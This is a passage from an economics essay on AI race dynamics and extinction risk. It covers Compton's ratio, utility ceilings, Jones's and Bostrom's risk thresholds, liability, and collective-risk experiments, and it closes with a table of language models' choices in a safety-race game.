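Compton's ratio greatly reduces the trust that restraint requires. In the build-or-pause game with a 20 percent risk and a defeat as bad as victory is good, a player should pause if it believes there is at least a 1 in 83,000 chance that its rival will pause too. The reckless equilibrium still exists, but it requires each side to be almost completely certain that the other will race.

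In Polborn's contest, Compton's ratio corresponds to a π of 0.000003. With two such players and a decisiveness, α, of 30, the risk in the safest equilibrium is about 22 in a million, which is seven times Compton's limit but still tiny. The risk stays high only if decisiveness grows in proportion to the loss. If α times π is always 3, the risk approaches 3/7, or about 43 percent, as π falls toward zero.

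For a π of 0.000003, this would require an α of a million. A player whose technology was stronger by one part in a million would then win 73 percent of the time. It is hard to think of a real contest that decisive, and a worse disaster does not make a contest more decisive. Polborn's warning that players may be extremely reckless for a trivial prize is therefore more convincing for losses of ten or a hundred times the prize than for extinction as Compton valued it. The exception is a contest in which the players expect each other to be fully reckless anyway.

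The cancellation in Tan's deployment race holds only if both countries' systems are equally dangerous, and as the loss grows, a smaller difference in risk is enough to change a country's decision. In the earlier example with an AGI worth 3 and a 20 percent risk, a country facing a shared loss of a million would prefer to follow if it thought its own system's risk exceeded its rival's by more than 1.4 in a million. For very large losses, the prize hardly matters, and each country's decision depends almost entirely on which system it believes is safer.

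### Infinite losses

Some people regard extinction as infinitely bad. If D is infinite, the lone actor's expected value of building, (1 − q)W − qD, is minus infinity for any q above zero. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is then exactly as bad as a 90 percent chance. Doing nothing also carries some chance of extinction, from an asteroid or a war for example, so every available action has an expected value of minus infinity, and the lone actor can't use expected value to choose between them.

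Expected utility theory normally rules out such values with an axiom called continuity. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, continuity requires that some gamble between A and C be exactly as good as B. Let A be an American victory, B a Nazi victory and C the end of mankind. On Compton's first view, no chance of C was small enough to make the gamble acceptable, so no finite utilities can represent his preferences.

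Polborn represents this attitude with a π of 0, which isn't quite right, because a player with a π of exactly 0 would not care who won the war even if there were no danger, and Compton plainly did care. A two-stage ranking fits him better. He prefers whatever makes extinction less likely, and considers who wins only when the chances of extinction are equal.

Players with this ranking may still race. In the build-or-pause game, a player whose rival is certain to build faces the same risk whatever it does, so it follows the tie-breaker and builds. If there is any chance that the rival will pause, the player pauses. In Tan's race, the same player would deploy a worthless AGI to stop a rival whose system was more dangerous by one part in a trillion.

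Few people treat their own deaths this way. Polborn points out that someone who would refuse to die for ten million dollars may still take a slightly more dangerous job for a higher wage. He thinks most people, including Compton once he had reflected, would also accept a small enough chance of extinction for a sufficiently good reason. Someone can reject that comparison because a worker risks only one life, and does so by choice. But anyone who gives absolute priority to preventing extinction would have to give up every other good to reduce its probability even slightly.

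An expected loss can also be infinite even when every possible loss is finite. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of a loss of 10, a 1 in 100 chance of a loss of 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If the chances instead started at 1 in 100 and fell a hundredfold each time, the expected loss would be about 0.11. Whether the expected loss is finite therefore depends on how fast the probabilities fall as the losses grow, and nobody has data on the most extreme cases.

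Martin Weitzman made this problem famous in his 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, which Tan cites as a case for aggressive precaution. Weitzman argued that limited evidence about how severe climate change could be leaves a "fat tail" of terrible outcomes, whose probabilities fall too slowly for the expected damage to be finite. His result assumes that welfare can fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Putting a floor under welfare makes the expected damage finite, but its size then depends heavily on where the floor is. Extinction is a natural floor because no disaster can destroy more, but how low to place it is as much an ethical question as an economic one.

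Finite but enormous losses cause their own difficulties. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) describes a series of trades, each of which raises the stakes enormously and lowers the probability slightly. The paper discusses gains, but the argument also works for losses. Most people would rather suffer some disaster for certain than face a 99.9 percent chance of one ten times as bad. Each further step multiplies the loss by ten and the probability by 0.999, so after about 13,800 steps the probability is down to one in a million. Anyone who makes the same choice at every step, and whose preferences are consistent across steps, must prefer suffering the first disaster for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of the last.

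The alternatives are also uncomfortable. Someone who refuses at some step thinks that making a disaster ten times worse matters less than making it a thousandth less likely. Accepting every step but rejecting the conclusion means having preferences that can't be ranked consistently. A limit on utility implies refusing at some step, and such a limit would apply to prizes as well.

How much this matters for extinction depends on how many future people are counted in the loss. Going from one death to the deaths of everyone alive today takes only ten steps, and the probability is then still 99 percent. Thousands of steps are relevant only if the loss includes an astronomical number of future people.

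### Whose loss counts

A selfish decision-maker loses only their own life in a human extinction, just as in a fatal car accident. Jones's figure of six years' consumption for each year of life gives a rough value for that loss. Suppose that winning would double the decision-maker's consumption for life, and that the added consumption is worth as much to them as the original. For each year of life, they then gain one year's original consumption if the technology works and lose the equivalent of six if it kills everyone. They break even when the risk of extinction is 1/7, or about 14 percent.

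Counting more people does not necessarily lower this figure. If everyone alive would share equally in both the gain and the loss, the loss is still six times the prize. If only one person in 25 would share the gain, but the decision-maker counts everyone's deaths, the loss is 150 times the prize and the break-even risk falls to 0.7 percent. To reach Compton's ratio of 333,000, the decision-maker would have to count about 55,000 future lives for each living person and assume that the prize would benefit none of them. It is disputed whether people who never come to exist have lost anything.

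In a race, the effect of future generations on the stakes ratio depends on how much they would care who won. The earlier contestant had a stakes ratio of 0.25, because winning was 20 better than losing and losing was 80 better than catastrophe. If it also counts a thousand descendants who have the same stake in survival and would live equally well under either winner, the ratio drops to about 0.00025. If each descendant would instead be 20 worse off under the rival, the ratio stays at 0.25. Concern for the distant future therefore doesn't guarantee caution. Somebody who expects a rival's victory to bring a permanent dictatorship, as Aschenbrenner does, can care about every future generation and still run a large risk.

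The value of the future also depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) separates the yearly risk that an individual dies, m, from the yearly risk of human extinction, M. Selfish people multiply next year's welfare by (1 − m)(1 − M), so they treat the two risks alike. People who care about their descendants as much as themselves can partly make up for their own deaths by having children, but extinction would kill their children too. For a family of constant size, m drops out and the factor is 1 − M.

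Suppose that m is 1 percent and that people raise their estimate of M from 0.1 to 1 percent. This is how much weight they would give to a benefit 50 years away:

| Whose welfare counts | M is 0.1% | M is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Only one's own | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| A family of constant size | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging a higher risk of extinction makes people less patient and less willing to invest in preventing it, which may make extinction even more likely. They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk.

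That exception is broad. With constant welfare, their formula values a family's future at 1/M years, which is 100 years when M is 1 percent. Cutting M from 2 to 1 percent adds 50 years, whereas cutting it from 11 to 10 percent adds only 0.9. But cutting M from 10 to 0.1 percent adds 990 years, slightly more than the 900 gained by cutting it from 1 to 0.1 percent. Pessimism therefore weakens the case for modest precautions, but not for a measure that removes most of the danger. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the same two economists find that a representative individual would spend massively to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and in some cases would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

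In a simple model by the philosopher David Thorstad, halving extinction risk from 20 to 10 percent is exactly as valuable as halving it from 2 to 1 percent, according to *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*. The first reduction prevents more disasters, but the future it saves is likely to be shorter. *Extinction risk and longtermism* accepts that economists discount the future for the chance of extinction, but argues that this does not defeat the case for giving the distant future great weight. How long a future people can expect depends on whether the danger lasts. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, people who survive this one can expect only four more, but if the risk falls to 1 percent a century after this one, they can expect 99.

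Other dangers also affect how much risk people should accept in a race, because they shorten the future that a catastrophe would be expected to destroy. If the prize is worth 10 years of welfare and the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent, a catastrophe destroys a future worth 1,000 years, and a lone actor's break-even risk is about 1 percent. If the yearly risk is 1 percent instead, the future is worth 100 years and the break-even risk rises to about 9 percent.

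The prize also grows if the technology would reduce those other dangers. A safe AI that cut the yearly risk from 1 to 0.1 percent would raise the value of the future from 100 to 1,000 years. Compared with never building it, the prize is 900 years and the loss is 100, so a lone actor who cared about the whole future would accept a risk of up to 90 percent. But an actor who can wait has a better option than never building. With the same numbers, if building now carries a 50 percent risk, a ten-year delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers that risk below about 46 percent.

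## Risk aversion and limits on how much a prize can be worth

In the last example, the prize was 900 more years of human survival. Companies and governments more often hope that AI will make them rich, and more money matters less to people who already have a lot. How quickly the value of extra wealth falls determines whether even an enormous fortune could justify a substantial risk of extinction.

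This is the central question of Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. Jones uses constant relative risk aversion, a standard assumption in economics about how people value wealth. A single number, γ (gamma), sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and if γ is 3, an eighth.

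Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and give death a value of 0, which is only a choice of scale. Jones's figure of six years' consumption for a year of life then gives the following values for a year at consumption c:

- 6 + log c if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility)
- 7 − 1/c if γ is 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2c²) if γ is 3

Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so there is no limit to how good life can get. When risk aversion (γ) is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility never reaches 7. The average American is already at 6, so even infinite consumption would make a person only one-sixth better off than that. Utility has an upper limit whenever γ is above 1.

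### The most risk that any fortune can justify

The ceiling on utility also limits the risk that a lone actor should accept. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The largest possible prize is the distance from today's utility to the ceiling, which is 1/(γ − 1), and the loss from extinction is v. Putting these into the lone actor's rule, W/(W + D), gives a maximum acceptable risk of

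1/(1 + v(γ − 1)).

With v at 6, the limit is 14 percent when γ is 2 and 8 percent when γ is 3. The limit rises toward 100 percent as γ falls toward 1. Under logarithmic utility, where γ equals 1, a large enough fortune can justify any risk short of certain extinction.

Jones's limits are lower because he compares AI with an economy that would grow by 2 percent a year without it, and that growth would eventually deliver much of the same benefit. With his discount and death rates, this comparison divides the limit by γ. The table also shows his results for a less powerful AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year, with and without medical advances that cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent.

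| γ | Limit from the formula | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 94% | 93% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 14% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 2.6% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, people would accept hardly any more risk for infinite consumption than for 10 percent growth, because 10 percent growth already takes them most of the way to the upper limit on utility.

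The same contrast appears when the decision-maker chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. Under logarithmic utility, that happens after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and the cumulative risk of extinction has reached 33 percent. If γ is 2, it happens after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the cumulative risk is 4 percent.

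Jones finds it unappealing that logarithmic utility would justify almost any gamble for infinite consumption, and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1. This is a reasonable argument for a limit on the prize's value, but it doesn't establish how high that limit is. Nobody has observed how people value a thousandfold increase in consumption, so the figures of 14 and 8 percent extrapolate a long way from ordinary choices.

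Rich people should also be more cautious than poor people, because they have less to gain and a better life to lose. If everyone has the same utility function and γ is 2, the highest extinction risk worth accepting is 1/(7c), where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the American average. This limit is 29 percent for someone who consumes half the average and 0.14 percent for someone who consumes a hundred times the average. On these assumptions, a billionaire who knowingly accepts a 10 percent risk of extinction must have a motive other than more consumption.

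The timing of the benefits matters too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over nearly all the tasks that hold production back. But someone could do great damage by attacking just one vital part of the economy, such as the financial system. So the danger may come well before most of the prize, which makes the gamble worse for anyone who discounts the future.

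### Longer lives as the prize

In Jones's model, medical progress raises the acceptable risk so much because years of life, unlike consumption, do not lose value as they accumulate. A second century of life is worth as much as the first, apart from discounting.

Caring more about the future can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk. For an AI that delivers infinite consumption, with γ at 2, Jones finds that a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if lifespans stay the same. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. The 91 percent figure is due in large part to population growth, since Jones holds the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. In a simpler example where the number of births each year is fixed and nobody discounts the future, doubling lifespans justifies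 a risk of at most 50 percent.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a much larger extension. He takes the average person alive today to have 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, that would rise to about 1,400. The loss from extinction is then 40 years and the prize is 1,360, so building superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

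Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97 percent risk. The figure ignores future generations, assumes the only choice is to build now or never, and treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He therefore also tries a utility function in which each extra year is worth less than the one before, with a γ of 0.26 taken from research on health choices. This would lower the 97 percent only to about 93 percent.

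Discounting has a much larger effect. At 3 percent a year, the average person's remaining life is worth about 18 present years under Bostrom's formulas, and a 1,400-year life is worth about 33. The acceptable risk falls to 44 percent. Even immortality would raise it only to 45 percent, so discounting caps the value of a long life, much as a γ above 1 caps the value of consumption.

The choice is also usually wider than building now or never. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until the technology is safer, and Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include that option. After correcting an error in the calculations, Houlden found that pausing is sometimes the best policy.

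How long to wait depends on whose survival counts. Suppose research reduces the risk from superintelligence by 10 percent of its current level each year. In Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), superintelligence would end all other threats, and the aim is to maximize humanity's chance of survival. If those other threats carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, humanity should wait until the risk from superintelligence falls to about 1 percent. Bostrom's formula for undiscounted years of life puts this threshold at about 19 percent for someone who expects to live another 40 years, and about 48 percent for an older leader who expects only 10 more.

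Binder points out that sharing a safety technique could be dangerous, because it could lower the risk enough to satisfy a selfish actor but not enough to make deployment good for humanity. If the technique cut the risk from 60 to 40 percent, the older leader would stop waiting, and the chance of extinction would be 40 percent, higher than it would have been after a longer wait.

It is hard to know how many leaders think this way. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* expected them to start considering life extension at about the time they start taking extinction seriously, because both ideas follow from taking superintelligence seriously. If so, persuading leaders that AI could kill everyone might also persuade some of them that it could extend their own lives.

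Such leaders would be hard to hold to a permanent pause. In the build-or-pause game, where the prize is 1,360 years and the loss is 40, each would build alone at any risk below 97 percent. They would accept a short pause more readily. At a 20 percent risk, someone with 40 years left should wait another year if that would lower the risk to 18 percent or less.

Bostrom favors developing AGI quickly and then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the finished system to study. The leading developer could pause alone for as long as its lead lasts. But he estimates that any lead is now only a few months, so a longer pause would probably require rivals to cooperate.

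### What happens to the loser

Jones models a decision-maker without rivals, but his utility functions can also describe contestants in a race. As an example that is not from Jones, suppose the winner gets 1,000 times today's consumption, catastrophe means extinction, and v is 6. The stakes ratio then depends on how the loser fares, as the table shows. The table also gives the highest risk of catastrophe a contestant would accept to avoid losing for certain but safely.

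| Loser's consumption | Stakes ratio, log utility | Accepted risk | Stakes ratio, γ of 2 | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 0.55 | 36% | 0.014 | 1.4% |
| Same as today's | 1.15 | 54% | 0.17 | 14% |
| Half of today's | 1.43 | 59% | 0.40 | 29% |
| A fifth of today's | 1.94 | 66% | 2.5 | 71% |

When the loser becomes ten times richer, a γ of 2 makes contestants far more cautious than logarithmic utility does. The winner has a hundred times as much as the loser, but both are so close to the upper limit on utility that the difference hardly matters. When the loser is left with a fifth of today's consumption, the higher γ makes contestants slightly more reckless, because it makes poverty much worse. Contestants accept the same risk under both utility functions when the loser has about 22 percent of today's consumption.

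Suppose that in the 2013 race everyone's capability is known, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and γ is 2. If the rival would prosper even after losing, the leader takes complete precaution. If losing would leave the rival with a fifth of today's consumption, the leader has to run an 86 percent risk of catastrophe to stay ahead.

This function probably exaggerates how bad poverty is. With γ at 2, it implies that life is worse than death for anyone with less than a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year on Jones's figures. Many people live on less and plainly want to go on living. Jones also cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that a year of life should be worth at least a year's consumption, since people must be alive to consume. At a fifth of today's consumption, the function makes a year of life worth only 0.4 times a year's consumption. The stakes ratio of 2.5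 is therefore probably too high if the loser is merely poor. It may be more realistic if the loser also loses freedom or safety, which consumption does not measure.

If the loser fears poverty, the winner can remove most of that fear by giving up a small share of its gains. A winner with 1,000 times today's consumption could give up 1 percent of its gains and raise the loser from a fifth of today's consumption to about ten times. With γ at 2, this would cut the stakes ratio from 2.5 to 0.014 and barely reduce the winner's utility. Windfall pledges and Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China rely on a similar idea. The loser would still have to believe that the winner will share its gains once it no longer needs to.

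Life extension affects the race in a similar way. If the winner shares its medical discoveries, a contestant lives equally long whoever wins. Longer life then raises the value of winning over losing and the value of losing over extinction by the same proportion, so the stakes ratio doesn't change. A contestant who wants to live for centuries has good reason to want somebody to build superintelligence, but no additional reason to take risks to beat a careful rival. If the winner keeps the treatment to itself, the loser gets 40 years instead of 1,400, and the stakes ratio is 34 even if life is otherwise equally good for both.

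Currie's bachelor's thesis, which was still an unfinished draft in February 2026, combines Jones's economy with the rules of the 2013 race. In this model the loser gets a fixed share of the winner's consumption, so growth makes both sides richer. As they get richer, the extra consumption from winning matters less to the follower and survival matters more, until the follower no longer wants to overtake the leader.

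Deterring the follower can take a very long time. In one of Currie's examples, utility is logarithmic, the loser gets 70 percent of what the winner has, and the leader's advantage equals 1.8 years of running the AI. A single decision-maker would run the AI for 40 years, with a 67 percent chance of survival. A leader who has to deter a follower must run it for about 140 years, until consumption has grown a millionfold, and the chance of survival falls to 25 percent. With γ at 2, Currie's formulas give about 13 years and an 88 percent chance of survival, compared with 4.5 years and 96 percent for a single decision-maker. Diminishing returns to wealth make this race much safer, though still riskier than it would be without a rival.

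Currie also finds that a poorer follower races harder, because it has more to gain from growth and would give up less consumption for survival. If the follower is behind because it is poor, this partly offsets the safety that comes from a larger lead. In extreme cases, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous.

How much the prize is worth depends heavily on how generous the winner would be. Currie bases his estimate partly on Japan, whose GDP per person was 77 percent of America's in 1980, 35 years after its defeat in the Second World War. One fairly generous peace is weak evidence of how the winner of an AI race would behave. Currie also doubts that the promise of shared growth would persuade China not to race.

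### Paying to reduce the risk

In his first paper, Jones asks how much risk people should accept. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

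How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's main example, AI carries a 1 percent risk of causing extinction ten years from now. Spending can cut that risk by at most half, and spending one year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. People who care only about themselves should spend 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. If they also care about one future generation as large as the present one, they should spend 29.5 percent.

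The inputs are very uncertain, so Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mainly when the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. The case for substantial spending therefore depends on safety research being reasonably effective, which Jones assumes rather than shows. People can accept that case even if they think extinction is unlikely and give no weight to future generations.

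These figures describe what society as a whole should spend. A company in a race has less reason to spend that much, because most of the people it would protect are neither its owners nor its customers. Jones calls the race between AI companies a classic prisoner's dilemma in an interview with Gilson (2026) for the Stanford Graduate School of Business. He imagines each company reasoning that it would not prevent a disaster by slowing down, and that it may be safer than its rivals. The first reason could be just as true in a stag hunt, and the second is Tan's saviour premium. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, which would spread the cost across all the competitors.

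### When owners cannot lose everything

A ceiling on utility limits what a contestant can gain, while limited liability limits what it can lose. Shareholders can lose their investment in a company, but they don't have to pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not fully compensate the victims of an accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that such companies take too little care.

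Suppose a company worth 100 would gain 200 by winning a race, and would be liable for 1,800 in damage if a disaster occurred. Its owners would accept a risk of disaster of up to 10 percent if they had to pay in full, but up to 67 percent if they could lose only the 100. Any damage beyond 100 falls on other people, so a disaster ten times as bad would not make the owners any more careful.

The incentive to take risks is strongest for a company that expects to go bankrupt if it loses. Its owners get nothing whether a rival wins or disaster strikes, so the denominator of the stakes ratio is zero and they will accept any risk for a chance of winning. They are in the same position as a team in the 2013 race with an enmity of 1, even if they feel no hostility toward their rivals.

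The biggest AI developers could pay for a moderately large disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers damages of about $20 billion, which insurers could mostly cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A smaller developer with large debts might not be able to pay, and no company could pay for a disaster that cost the world many trillions.

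*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making developers of the most advanced models liable for catastrophes even if they were not at fault, up to a fixed limit, as many countries do for nuclear power. It argues that a company's ability to pay already limits its liability, and that a legal limit makes that liability easier to insure, in response to the concern that a limit might encourage recklessness. This is persuasive if the limit is close to what the company could pay anyway, but a much lower limit would protect owners from losses that might otherwise have made them careful.

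No payment could compensate for extinction, and no insurer would survive to make one. But limited liability would not protect the owners from dying too, so it distorts their choices most for disasters they expect to survive, such as a major cyberattack or an epidemic in which most people live. For extinction, a company's choices depend on whether the people who control it weigh their own lives, and other people's, against its profits. If they consider only profits, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, the company loses no more from extinction than from bankruptcy.

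## Experiments on whether a large shared loss produces restraint

Economists and psychologists have used laboratory games, mostly designed with climate change in mind, to test how people respond to the threat of a shared loss. Players in a group spend small sums to avert a disaster that would hurt every member. They don't compete for a prize, so the only temptation is to save money and let the others pay.

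### A disaster with a known threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students exchanged nonbinding proposals for the group's total and nonbinding pledges about their own purchases.

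Buying chips is the equivalent of precaution. Without the disaster, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a cheap chip costs €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to its buyer but €0.50 to the group. The disaster can change this. If all ten members plan to buy 15 chips each, one who buys none saves €6 and forgoes €0.75 in payments, for a gain of €5.25, but the group then falls short. The size of the loss therefore decides what kind of game they are playing:

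- Below €2.50, the group does better to let the disaster happen.
- Between €2.50 and €5.25, the group should prevent it, but each member gains by buying nothing.
- Above €5.25, nobody gains by dropping out if the others do their share, so restraint is an equilibrium. Buying nothing is still an equilibrium too, as in a stag hunt.

The €15 loss was nearly three times the €5.25 cost of restraint. A member pays that cost for the 15 chips whatever the others do, but avoids the loss only if the other nine do their part. By the same rule as in the RAND model, a member should therefore buy the chips if the chance that all nine do their part is at least 35 percent. If the nine decide independently, each has to be about 89 percent likely to do so.

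Eight of the ten groups avoided the disaster. In a second version, a spinning wheel set the loss between €10 and €20 after the students had bought their chips, and all ten groups avoided it. Even the smallest possible loss was large enough to support restraint, so its exact size didn't matter. In a theoretical paper, *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), Barrett writes of such cases that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

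The two failures show that one person can break such an agreement. Of the 200 students in these two versions, only two bought far fewer chips than they had pledged, and each caused a disaster for their whole group.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In two further versions, a spin of the wheel set the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. None of the 20 groups avoided the disaster. On average, the groups proposed a total of about 167 chips, pledged about 157 and bought fewer than 80.

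With the threshold equally likely to be anywhere in that range, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to a member facing a €15 loss. The chip also pays each member €0.05, so each gains €0.20 and the ten together gain €2. But a member who has used up the cheap chips must pay €1 for it. The uncertainty therefore turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because each member would like somebody else to buy the chip.

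A larger loss would make up for uncertainty about the tipping point. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) shows that complete safety is an equilibrium only if the loss is at least €0.95 for each chip of width in the range of possible tipping points. The experiment kept the loss at €15, so the range could be at most about 16 chips wide for complete safety to be an equilibrium, and tested ranges both narrower and wider than that.

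| Possible thresholds | Loss needed for stable restraint | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Members who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €5.25 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €9.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €19 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €28.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €95 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups. The rows between them are stronger evidence, because behavior changed roughly where the theory predicted. Even so, with thresholds from 145 to 155, where the loss was large enough in theory to produce restraint, six of the ten groups still left some risk.

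Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that fear of a climate catastrophe won't by itself make countries cut emissions enough, because nobody knows where the tipping points are. This conclusion may not extend to extinction. According to their formula, a loss of €95 would have made complete safety stable even with the widest range, but they did not test a loss that large. Similarly, in the safest equilibrium of Polborn's contest, players facing an unknown threshold take less risk as the loss grows.

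Real uncertainty may be harder to deal with than a random draw with known odds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and uncertainty was most harmful when players didn't know the probabilities either. AI developers are in that position, since nobody can give them reliable odds of a catastrophe.

### Larger risks and the effect of talking

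In an earlier game, published in 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues varied how much players could expect to lose. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes it, each of six players started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund fell short of €120, each player had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of losing all their remaining money.

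A player who contributed a fair share of the target, €20, was certain to keep the other €20 if the group succeeded. In a group that contributed nothing, each player could expect to keep €36 at the lowest risk, €20 at the middle one and €4 at the highest. The target was therefore worth reaching only at the highest risk, 90 percent, and even then only about half the groups reached it. Contributions rose when the risk was high, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, but most groups narrowly missed the target, so their contributions gave them no protection.

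This is direct evidence that people respond to a larger expected shared loss. The experiment also resembles a stag hunt in which the loss from failing to coordinate varies. But at the lower risks players have no reason to coordinate, whereas in Goeree and Holt's effort game they still had one at the higher charge.

Milinski's players could not exchange promises. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used nearly the same game with 240 people in Australia, but let players make proposals and pledges in rounds 1 and 6. A group that missed the $120 target was certain to lose 90 percent of its remaining money, the same expected loss as in Milinski's riskiest version. Nine of the ten groups reached the target. The experiments differed in other ways, but communication is a plausible reason for much of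 the improvement.

Other groups in the same study knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Just three of these ten groups reached $120, but Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that the best total for such a group is about $107, because complete safety would cost more than it was worth. Purely selfish players would have paid about $11. The groups averaged $101, close to the best total, though even that total leaves a 56 percent chance of disaster.

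For some groups, a warning before round 6 narrowed the range. When the new range was $108 to $132, average payments rose to $124 and seven of ten groups reached $120, although with so few groups the improvement over three in ten could be due to chance. Only two groups paid the $132 that would have guaranteed safety. A vaguer warning, with a range of $84 to $156, helped only slightly. Evidence about a danger can therefore change behavior even when it arrives halfway through, but it may have to be precise.

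### People in an AI race

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds a prize for winning but has no shared loss. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 finished the game. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

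A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. For a winner that had always chosen unsafe development, the probability of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. The probability was proportionally lower for a winner that had sometimes chosen safe development. The rival lost nothing, so the experiment tests how people respond to a greater private risk and cannot show how they respond to a shared one.

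In a race of nine rounds, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 if it is 60 percent and 7 if it is 90 percent. Although mutual safety is much better for both players at the two higher risks, people still chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time at each of them, compared with 64 percent at the lowest risk.

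Part of the explanation may be that a little recklessness remained profitable. If the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival is always safe, a player who chooses unsafe development in one of nine rounds wins outright instead of tying, with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. The player's expected payoff is 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. A shared loss would not remove this temptation if one unsafe choice added just as little risk.

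Domingos and Han found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent versions, the comparison they had planned in advance. They added the 10 percent version later. People's general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. The rival's last move was the best predictor. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one.

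This looks like the behavior of players in a stag hunt, though the analysis can't show that one player's move caused the next. The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect appeared only after rounds in which both players had been safe, and it was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

The game comes from the theoretical model in *To regulate or not*. The model's conclusions stay the same when the racers share the setback, but Domingos and Han did not test whether people's behavior also stays the same.

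### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven large language models play the same two-player game. The table shows how often five of the models chose unsafe development, along with the rates for people and the predictions of Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population.

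| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

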